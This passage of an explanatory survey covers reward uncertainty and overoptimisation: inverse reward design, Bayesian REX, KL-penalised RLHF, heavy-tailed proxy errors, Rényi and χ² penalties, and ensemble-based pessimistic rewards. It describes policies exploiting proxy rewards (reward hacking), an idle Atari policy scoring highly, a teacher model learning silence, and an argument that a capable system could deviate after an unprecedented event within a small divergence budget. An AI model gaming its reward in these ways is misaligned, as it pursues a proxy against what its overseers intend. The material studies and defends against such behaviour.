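Suppose the robot's route crosses a rug and a mat, and the robot has two sampled reward functions. One deducts 3 points only for the rug, and the other deducts 3 points only for the mat. The route's total penalty is 3 under either function, but taking the worst weights at each step gives a penalty of 6, which neither function supports. If a detour has a penalty of 4, the robot takes it only under the per-step rule.

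The per-step rule is more conservative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also worked substantially better with approximate inference. They suggest this is because it needs only one sample that penalises any given terrain, and different samples can penalise different terrains. The whole-trajectory rule protects the robot from several unfamiliar terrains at once only if a single sample penalises all of them. Both rules also require the designer to choose a reference point for measuring rewards, which a later section covers.

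### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how often a robot using inverse reward design entered lava and compared it with a robot that took the written reward literally.

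In one of the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the other, it had two sets of sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test, where one set's reading matched the target and the other's matched grass. Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that entered lava in both versions. With the disagreeing sensors, the robot headed for the terrain that both sets identified as the target.

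These tests are easier than real use, since a designer who forgets lava won't build a lava detector. In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that differed between terrains. The intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no value for lava. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. A robot that took this reward literally gave lava an arbitrary value, while one using inverse reward design still avoided most of the lava. Some reward functions consistent with training gave lava's unusual readings a low reward, so planning for the worst case steered the robot away from them.

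In the other condition, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the written reward applied to the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell a target, and the literal robot would go there. Inverse reward design did worse because it searched for a reward that was linear in the robot's features, while the training behaviour came from planning on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of those features. It had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour while also estimating the uncertainty in that reward.

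The experiment shows that a robot can avoid a danger its designer left out, even without a feature for it. But the researchers simulated Alice instead of testing human designers, and they chose the per-step rule after comparing planners on the same kinds of problem. The method also needs the true reward to be close to something in its hypothesis space. The researchers note that a linear reward probably couldn't represent what Alice wanted if the robot saw each terrain only as a red, green and blue value.

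Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tried a similar idea on a ground robot in a simulated village. A person drove it along asphalt in an area without mud. A standard maximum-likelihood fit left mud's weight at zero and gave grass a weight of −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. On three test routes it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud. The team's Bayesian method with a uniform prior cut this to 21%, 0% and 0%, but its path on the second route was 63% longer.

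Ellis and colleagues' cautious rule never took effect, although they attribute the robot's avoidance of mud to its uncertainty about mud. The rule gives a terrain the lowest allowed weight, −2, if an uncertainty measure that runs from 0 to 1 reaches 0.99. For mud, the measure was 0.98, so the robot used the posterior mean, −0.69. That mean was negative largely because the allowed weights (−2, −1, 0 and 1) average −0.5. The robot avoided mud because of where the prior was centred, and it might have gone back in if the allowed weights had averaged zero.

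### From grids to Atari games

Sampling from a posterior over rewards is slow when every candidate requires solving a planning problem. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a single sample for an Atari video game would take more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The paper instead proposes Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which uses comparisons between recorded games. To measure how well a candidate reward explains a comparison, the computer only has to add up that reward over the two recordings and apply the standard model of choice.

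The method first trains a neural network to compress each screen into 64 features, using the comparisons along with tasks such as predicting the next frame or the action between two frames. It then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. The feature totals for each recording never change, so the computer can store them. With 66 comparisons among 12 recordings, a laptop drew 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes. Once a policy's average features have been calculated, scoring it under all the samples takes one matrix multiplication.

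In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Brown and colleagues scored four policies of increasing quality and one that never did anything. The idle policy's true score was zero, but because it ran for 99,994 steps before the emulator stopped it, it had the highest mean score under the posterior, 102.5. The next best policy had 57.6. The idle policy's 5% value at risk, however, was −1,557, far below every other policy's, because small errors in the reward at each step add up over a long game. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, calls this approach the first practical way to detect reward hacking automatically.

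The speed comes from keeping everything except the last layer fixed. If the fixed layers discard the features that make a screen dangerous, none of the 100,000 samples can penalise those features, and the posterior will still show little uncertainty. The comparisons in these experiments also came from true game scores, so they contained no human error.

Bayesian REX measures a policy's risk but doesn't train the policy to reduce it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL's objective to train policies to reduce risk in continuous environments with unknown dynamics. At each update, the algorithm runs the current policy and scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy to do better under the reward functions where it does worst, while also improving its average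 performance across all the sampled reward functions. The set of worst reward functions changes as the policy changes. Scoring the same trajectories many times takes more computation but no extra experience, which is usually scarcer.

### When the posterior is only approximate

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a faster way to learn from demonstrations, called QVIRL. It estimates Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the total future reward from taking it and then acting optimally. Going from rewards to Q-values requires solving a planning problem, but the reverse takes a single step:

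R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a discount on future reward. For each situation and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. The closer two positions are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their Q-values. Training fits the network to the expert's choices, with a penalty for moving away from the prior over rewards.

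The unknown-tile example described earlier used QVIRL. A larger test used 100 random 64-cell grids, with five short demonstrations per grid. The researchers compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method used as the reference posterior, and with AVRIL, an earlier fast method. For each method, they trained one policy to maximise the mean and another to maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of cases. In the table, 0 is the true return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best possible policy. The last two columns evaluate every policy under ValueWalk's posterior.

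| Policy | True return | Mean under posterior | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk's posterior, caution lowered the average by 4.4 points and raised the worst tenth by 2.2. With QVIRL's, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst tenth by only 0.7. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors. The paper suggests that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less accurately than the mean. This is a serious weakness for a cautious planner, because CVaR depends entirely on the tail.

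Caution helped AVRIL most, even though its posterior was the least accurate. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells, and planning on its posterior mean did worse than acting at random. The paper also tests QVIRL on a simulated lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, but reports risk-averse policies only for grids.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback of this approach, which is that a risk-averse robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava: both are unfamiliar. If its estimate of an unfamiliar object's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, subtracting two standard deviations gives −20 whether the object is wonderful or terrible. CVaR doesn't solve this, because it averages only the worst cases, and an object that might be wonderful or terrible still has bad ones.

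In the grid test, the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward but −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior, because it passes through cells that the demonstrations never covered. A cautious planner would instead choose a policy worth about 76.

Brown and colleagues found a more extreme case in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy layers of bricks. They compared several policies, including one trained on the MAP estimate of the reward and one that never released the ball:

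| Policy | Mean under posterior | 5% value at risk | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

The policy trained on the MAP reward was almost ten times as good as the best partly trained one, but it ranked below doing nothing on value at risk. The best recording available to the learner scored only 32, so the learner had no examples of reaching the upper layers of bricks, and the comparisons did not rule out that hitting them was bad. Using value at risk to detect reward hacking would have flagged the wrong policy here. The researchers then added one recording of each disputed policy, ranking the successful one above the original 12 recordings and the idle one below them. The successful policy's value at risk rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell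 to −13.5.

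## How does a penalty for leaving a reference policy pull a system toward its default?

Pessimistic rules need a posterior over reward functions. Developers of language models usually have only a single learned reward, so they limit how far training can move the model from a reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore looks for the policy π that maximises

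E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response drawn from the new policy π, r is the learned reward and π₀ is the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 100 times, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

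### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. The new policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

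Suppose the household robot's routine from last month went around the heirloom's shelf in 90% of runs, passed close to it in 9% and reached across it in 1%. The learned reward reflects only the time saved. It is 0 for going around, 1 for passing close and 4 for reaching across.

| Policy | Go round | Pass close | Reach across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Trained, β = 4 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
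| Trained, β = 1, rewards halved | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A robot that maximised only the learned reward would always reach across. At β = 1, that policy would earn 4 points but incur a penalty of 4.6, so it would do worse than the old routine. The best policy at β = 1 still reaches across 32 times as often as the old routine, and it raises the average learned reward from 0.13 to 1.44. At β = 4, the best policy reaches across in only 3% of runs and its average learned reward is 0.22, so the robot gives up most of the time it could have saved.

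If two responses have the same learned reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference policy. This is useful when the reward leaves something out. For example, if two routes are equally fast and only one disturbs the heirloom, the robot keeps whatever preference it had between them last month. But the penalty does not account for uncertainty. The robot's beliefs about the heirloom and the plastic vase have the same mean, so if the old routine reached across both shelves equally often, the new policy will too. Pessimistic reward scores, the subject of the next section, are meant to account for this uncertainty.

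### Why shrinkage now matters

When the robot only maximised its reward, halving every reward did not change its choice. With the penalty, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and at β = 1 this lowers the chance of reaching across from 32% to 7%, so a cautious estimate of the rewards makes the robot act more cautiously here.

Suppose the old routine tidied fast in 10% of runs, and the owner picks the faster recording every time. The gaps estimated earlier with the N(0,1) prior were 0.40, 0.88 and 2.13 after one, three and 20 picks. At β = 1, these gaps would make the robot tidy fast in 14%, 21% and 48% of runs, so it leaves its default gradually as evidence builds up. Without a prior, the estimated gap would be infinite after one pick, and the robot would always tidy fast, whatever the value of β.

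The same property makes β hard to interpret, because the scale of the rewards depends on the rationality coefficient b the designer chooses. Without a prior on the rewards, a designer who assumes b = 2 instead of b = 1 fits rewards half as large and gets a more cautious policy from the same answers and the same β. A later section covers a theorem that the right penalty makes limited feedback useful.

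### The reference policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and Z is the normalising constant. They assume that rewards are never positive, so that the likelihood is a valid probability. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive, then at β = 1, π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

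Subtracting 4 from each of the robot's rewards makes them fit this reading without changing the policy. At β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.018 for going round, 0.050 for passing close and 1 for reaching across. If the robot drew routes at random from last month's routine and accepted each with these probabilities, it would accept about 3% of them, and the accepted routes would have exactly the same distribution as the trained policy.

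This posterior describes what the system will do, whereas those in earlier sections describe what people might want. It is computed as if the learned reward were correct, so if the reward model wrongly gives reaching across 4 points, the error counts as strong evidence for reaching across. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that a policy can learn to exploit it.

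"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" defends its view by arguing that the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly, so a language model trained this way becomes repetitive. The paper concludes that RLHF works because it keeps the model close to a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward.

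The reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Because no computer can list every response a language model might give, developers often approximate the target with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the penalty included and adjusts the model (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sample from the target without training the language model. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and at intervals drops those with low predicted reward and copies those with high predicted reward. In three test environments it beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement-learning method. The method also allows a user to keep only the highest-scoring attempt at the end, but this moves further from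 the default than the posterior does.

A designer can also change the prior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports that using human feedback from the start of a language model's training tends to work better than adding it only during fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also describes the ideal solution, which real training may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward.

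### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a new policy can have an enormous proxy reward even when its small divergence from the old one suggests that the two behave much alike. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than they would be under any exponential curve.

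Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains at least 10 points on average with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, and its divergence is about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where scores exceed t with probability exp(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

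Repeating this with ever higher scores makes the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same average true reward as the reference policy, however high its proxy reward. The formula for π* also fails, because a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β.

The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies. A real language model has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. The result therefore matters in practice only if the scores look heavy-tailed over a very wide range.

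The two reward models they tested, a small OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, mostly did not. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 points, too little to justify the divergence. They did not search all possible sequences and could not rule out worse ones.

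The penalty can fail even when the proxy's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward and that the true reward has no upper limit. But errors in real reward models probably depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre responses. Those errors vary more widely than quality does, so the highest-scoring responses are mostly mediocre ones that the proxy overrates, and selecting for a high enough score does not improve quality. They suggest that such dependence explains why other researchers saw true reward fall during training even though reward models appear light-tailed.

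The simplest remedy is to bound the reward or transform it to remove the heavy tail. This can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Other penalties

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, so a huge increase in a rare response's probability adds little. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. The two policies in the example above have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats. With Rényi divergence, the penalty for achieving the same gain is larger when the policy exploits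 a rarer behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to constants. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. At order 2, finite variance is enough for a simpler bound, which therefore covers the 1/t³ example. Both bounds limit how much the proxy reward can rise, but neither guarantees any true reward.

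They tested the idea on a small language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the learned scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This keeps the ranking of responses but changes the best policy under a KL penalty. Raising the robot's rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to the 8th power would make it reach across every time at β = 1. With the KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The result was similar when the heavy tails came from an attack on a reward model.

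These tests don't show which measure is better. All the main runs used a penalty coefficient of 1, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or above is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The researchers also say that widely used reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create the problem.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, examine the drawbacks of the extra caution by comparing the KL penalty with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which is closely related to Rényi divergence of order 2. The χ² penalty makes a response's weight grow linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. They find that this protects against errors at the top of the scale, but can miss excellent responses when high scores are rare and the reward model is informative. Their method estimates the shape of the scores for each prompt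 and adjusts the penalty to match, and they report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Their rewards are bounded, and by "heavy-tailed" they mean that many responses score near the maximum, so their results don't directly test the claim by Kwa and colleagues.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

So far we have assumed that people trust the reference policy. In practice, it is often a model trained to predict what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to such a model does not keep a system close to the people the model imitates.

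Suppose the robot learned last month's routine from recordings of its owner, who would never reach across the heirloom's shelf. No recording showed the shelf, so the imitation policy gives reaching across it a 1% chance because nothing has ruled it out. At β = 1, training raises that chance to 32%. The trained policy is only 0.91 nats from the imitation policy, but its divergence from the owner's own behaviour is infinite, because it sometimes reaches across the shelf and she never would.

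Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. The imitator considers every computable model of a person's behaviour and gives a model whose program is n bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a policy with almost the highest possible reward. If describing the event and the switch takes k extra bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2⁻ᵏ times the original's. As with the heirloom's 5%, the data can't change this ratio, because the two models have made the same predictions so far.

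Once the event happens, a system can follow the twin's policy with a total divergence of about k bits. If k is 30, that is about 21 nats, however long the system runs. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and the researchers prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The argument shows danger only if near-maximal proxy reward is harmful, the system is capable enough to find a policy that achieves it, and the allowed divergence is large enough to let the system switch to that policy. The idealised imitator can't be built, but the researchers defend it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction. They suggest that if such a predictor has this flaw, improved real ones may too.

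Their experiment tests part of the mechanism. The language model Mixtral served as the reference policy for a teacher in a written conversation and also played the student. The teacher earned reward when a classifier judged the student's replies positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers gave the teacher a total divergence budget for each 256-token conversation instead of fixing β, because a fixed penalty either failed to restrain a high-reward strategy or stopped the teacher from learning at all.

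With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of the budget early on, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the conversation had become silent. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence, but less successfully. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat teacher.

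A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a 1 in 22,000 chance certain. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. Lengthening the conversation under the same budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the silences were at least as frequent. The researchers therefore recommend limiting total divergence. The experiment involved only a few training runs and did not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, or whether a system would wait for an unprecedented event.

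A Rényi penalty would not solve this problem. The twin's policy never gives a course of action more than 2ᵏ times the probability that the idealised imitator gives it, so even a measure that gives large ratios more weight comes to about k bits at most. Cohen and colleagues also show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, would be worse than a KL limit. If the old routine reached across the shelf once in a billion runs, the robot trained with β = 1 would do so about once in 21 million, while a total variation limit of 0.3 would let it do so in 30% of runs.

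One remedy is to use a cautious imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives going round, passing close and reaching across probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0, and another gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The imitator uses 0.70, 0.05 and 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.25. Because the imitator never reaches across, doing so carries an infinite penalty. If the set includes the true model of the person, any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person.

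The guarantee depends on that inclusion, and nobody has a practical way to build the imitator. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. The remedy also limits how far a system can improve on human behaviour.

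## Does counting a reward model's uncertainty prevent overoptimisation?

A penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how far training can move the robot's policy away from it, but it treats the learned reward as correct. Suppose the household robot's reward model still gives 0 for going round the heirloom's shelf, 1 for passing close and 4 for reaching across. The true reward for reaching across is 0, because the risk to the heirloom cancels the benefit of the time saved. The table shows what happens as the designer weakens the penalty.

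| Policy | Divergence (nats) | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's routine | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Trained, β = 4 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Trained, β = 2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 4.20 | 3.82 | 0.02 |

Both rewards rise as β falls to 1. At β = 0.5, the learned reward more than doubles, but the true reward drops below its starting point. This is *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy reward so hard that the true reward falls while the proxy rises.

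Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) gave the best-known demonstration of overoptimisation in language models. They trained policies on a proxy reward model and used a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for people's judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) still treat that divergence as the standard sign of a policy exploiting its reward model.

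The robot's reward model is right about passing close but wrong about reaching across, which no recording showed. If the model also gave its uncertainty about each route, training could discount the score for reaching across and keep the score for passing close. But a standard reward model outputs only a score, so the designer has to get the uncertainty some other way.

### Estimating the uncertainty

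Most developers estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, sometimes resampling the data for each, and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. To save computation, the models can share one language model, each with its own small output layer (a "head") or small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off random units on each run, so the score varies slightly, and that variation serves as the uncertainty.

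The spread of an ensemble's scores can be meaningless if its members don't share a zero point. Suppose one member scores two responses at 4 and 2, and another scores them at 104 and 102. Both members predict the same choice with the same probability, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 71. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty that centres the scores on zero, and reports that developers often overlook this step.

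A Bayesian last layer also needs only one model. Like Bayesian REX, it keeps the network frozen and learns only the weights on its final features z, but it approximates their posterior by a Gaussian instead of sampling. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = I/s² + Σ p(1 − p)(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

Here s is the prior's standard deviation, I is the identity matrix, and the sum is over the comparisons. For each comparison, z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability of the answer given. A comparison adds precision only along the directions in which its two responses differ. With s = 1, the owner's 400 evenly split answers about the plastic vase raise its entry in H from 1 to 101, which gives the standard deviation of about 0.1 used earlier. The heirloom's entry and standard deviation both stay at 1.

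A network can also learn to output a distribution of rewards, for example as a mean and a variance or a set of quantiles. According to Yang and colleagues, the variance in such models captures noise in the data, whereas ensembles and Bayesian methods aim to capture uncertainty caused by a shortage of data. The owner has given many answers about the vase, but they are noisy, so a robot that treated noise as a reason for caution might avoid the vase as carefully as the heirloom.

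### Are the estimates accurate?

Yang and colleagues compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. They trained reward models on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a common benchmark. They put an interval around each response's score and counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. They ranked the methods by rewarding confident correct predictions and penalising confident wrong ones.

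The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods keep that network frozen, and both did much better with one already tuned for reward modelling than with a general language model. The tuning, done by the network's developers, had used about 26 million comparisons. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

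The predicted preference probabilities were usually within 0.10 of the observed frequencies on average. The error of the upper and lower bounds was usually below 0.04, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on a general model with 32 billion parameters. This second measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so an interval wide enough to cover everything would score perfectly.

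Accuracy on a benchmark may also be a poor predictor of accuracy during training. A policy moves toward the responses that score highest, so its reward depends more on the reward model's errors at the top of the scale than on the average error. Yang and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their tests, so they can't show whether better estimates of this kind reduce overoptimisation.

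The usual training labels may make the uncertainty estimates worse. If one person is 51% sure that A is better than B and another is 99% sure, the dataset records both answers as "A". Hahami and colleagues say this harms calibration and suggest also recording how confident each person was.

### Why plain Bayesian averaging rewards uncertainty

Suppose the designer has a trustworthy distribution p over the reward r of each response. Training requires a single number per response, so the designer must choose how to summarise the distribution. Hahami and colleagues derive two ways to do this, which differ only in sign.

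The first follows the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood that a response is good. If r is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over its possible values, so the new policy is proportional to π₀ × E[exp(r/β)]. A certain reward would give the same policy if it equalled

β log E[exp(r/β)]

This *effective reward* is never below the mean. The exponential function is convex, so a possible reward above the mean raises the average likelihood by more than one equally far below the mean reduces it. For a Gaussian belief, the effective reward is the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. The calculation is correct Bayesian reasoning under that likelihood, but it makes the policy favour the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, so adding uncertainty to a reward model and applying Bayes' rule will make overoptimisation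 worse.

For the second answer, imagine an opponent who replaces p with another distribution q in order to lower the expected reward, and who pays β × KL(q ‖ p) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

min over q of (E_q[r] + β × KL(q ‖ p))

Let C = E[exp(−r/β)] and let q* be p × exp(−r/β) / C, which shifts probability toward low rewards. The total then equals β × KL(q ‖ q*) − β log C. The divergence is zero when q = q*, so the minimum is

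−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This value is never above the mean. For a Gaussian belief, it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the opponent and the penalty on the policy, but they note that the two could differ.

This score lets the robot treat its two shelves differently under a KL penalty. Reaching across either shelf is worth 1 point on average, so at β = 0.5 an ordinary reward model would multiply the old routine's probability of each reach by about 7.4, before rescaling. The pessimistic score is 0.99 for the vase's shelf and 0 for the heirloom's, which gives multipliers of 7.2 and 1. The optimistic score for the heirloom's shelf is 2, which gives a multiplier of 55.

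### Five reward models and one dissenter

Suppose the designer trains five reward models, and they score reaching across the heirloom's shelf at 4, 4, 4, 4 and −6. These scores have a mean of 2 and a sample variance of 20, which the variance formula uses. The table compares the optimistic and pessimistic scores with the formula's result.

| β | Optimistic | Pessimistic, exact | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
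|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.70 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −4.4 | −8 |

The opponent raises the dissenting model's weight from 20% to 75% at β = 4, and to more than 99.9% at β = 1. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution increases, so the exact score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest of the five models' scores.

Developers already combined ensembles by taking the mean, taking the worst case, or subtracting a hand-tuned multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the variance rule is exact for Gaussian beliefs if the multiple is 1/(2β), so the strength of the pessimism no longer needs separate tuning. Weakening the KL penalty then automatically makes the system more cautious about uncertain rewards.

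In the last row of the table, however, the variance formula gives −8, which is lower than any model's score, so no weighting of the five models could justify it. Like the rule that subtracts two standard deviations, the formula does not depend on the direction of the disagreement. If four models scored a response at 0 and one scored it at 10, the mean and variance would be the same as before, and at β = 4 the formula would again give −0.5, while the exact score would be about 0.8.

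Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate anything more detailed. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. The exact formula tends to give too high a score when a small ensemble happens to contain no low one. Fixing the multiple at 1/(2β) also means it can't be adjusted to correct for a badly calibrated ensemble. If the ensemble's standard deviations are half what they should be, the deduction is a quarter of the right size. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not test this default.

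At β = 1, a robot using the optimistic score reaches across the shelf in 28% of runs, one using the mean in 6%, and one using the exact pessimistic score in about 0.01%. With the pessimistic score, the robot's mean true reward also keeps rising as β falls, from 0.21 at β = 1 to 0.42 at β = 0.5. In this example, disagreement from one of the five is enough to prevent overoptimisation.

### What a lower bound can guarantee

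The theoretical case for pessimism in learning from comparisons dates from 2023, when Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They showed that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward can perform badly even when the estimate converges to the true reward, while a policy trained on a lower confidence bound performs well if the data cover good behaviour well enough.

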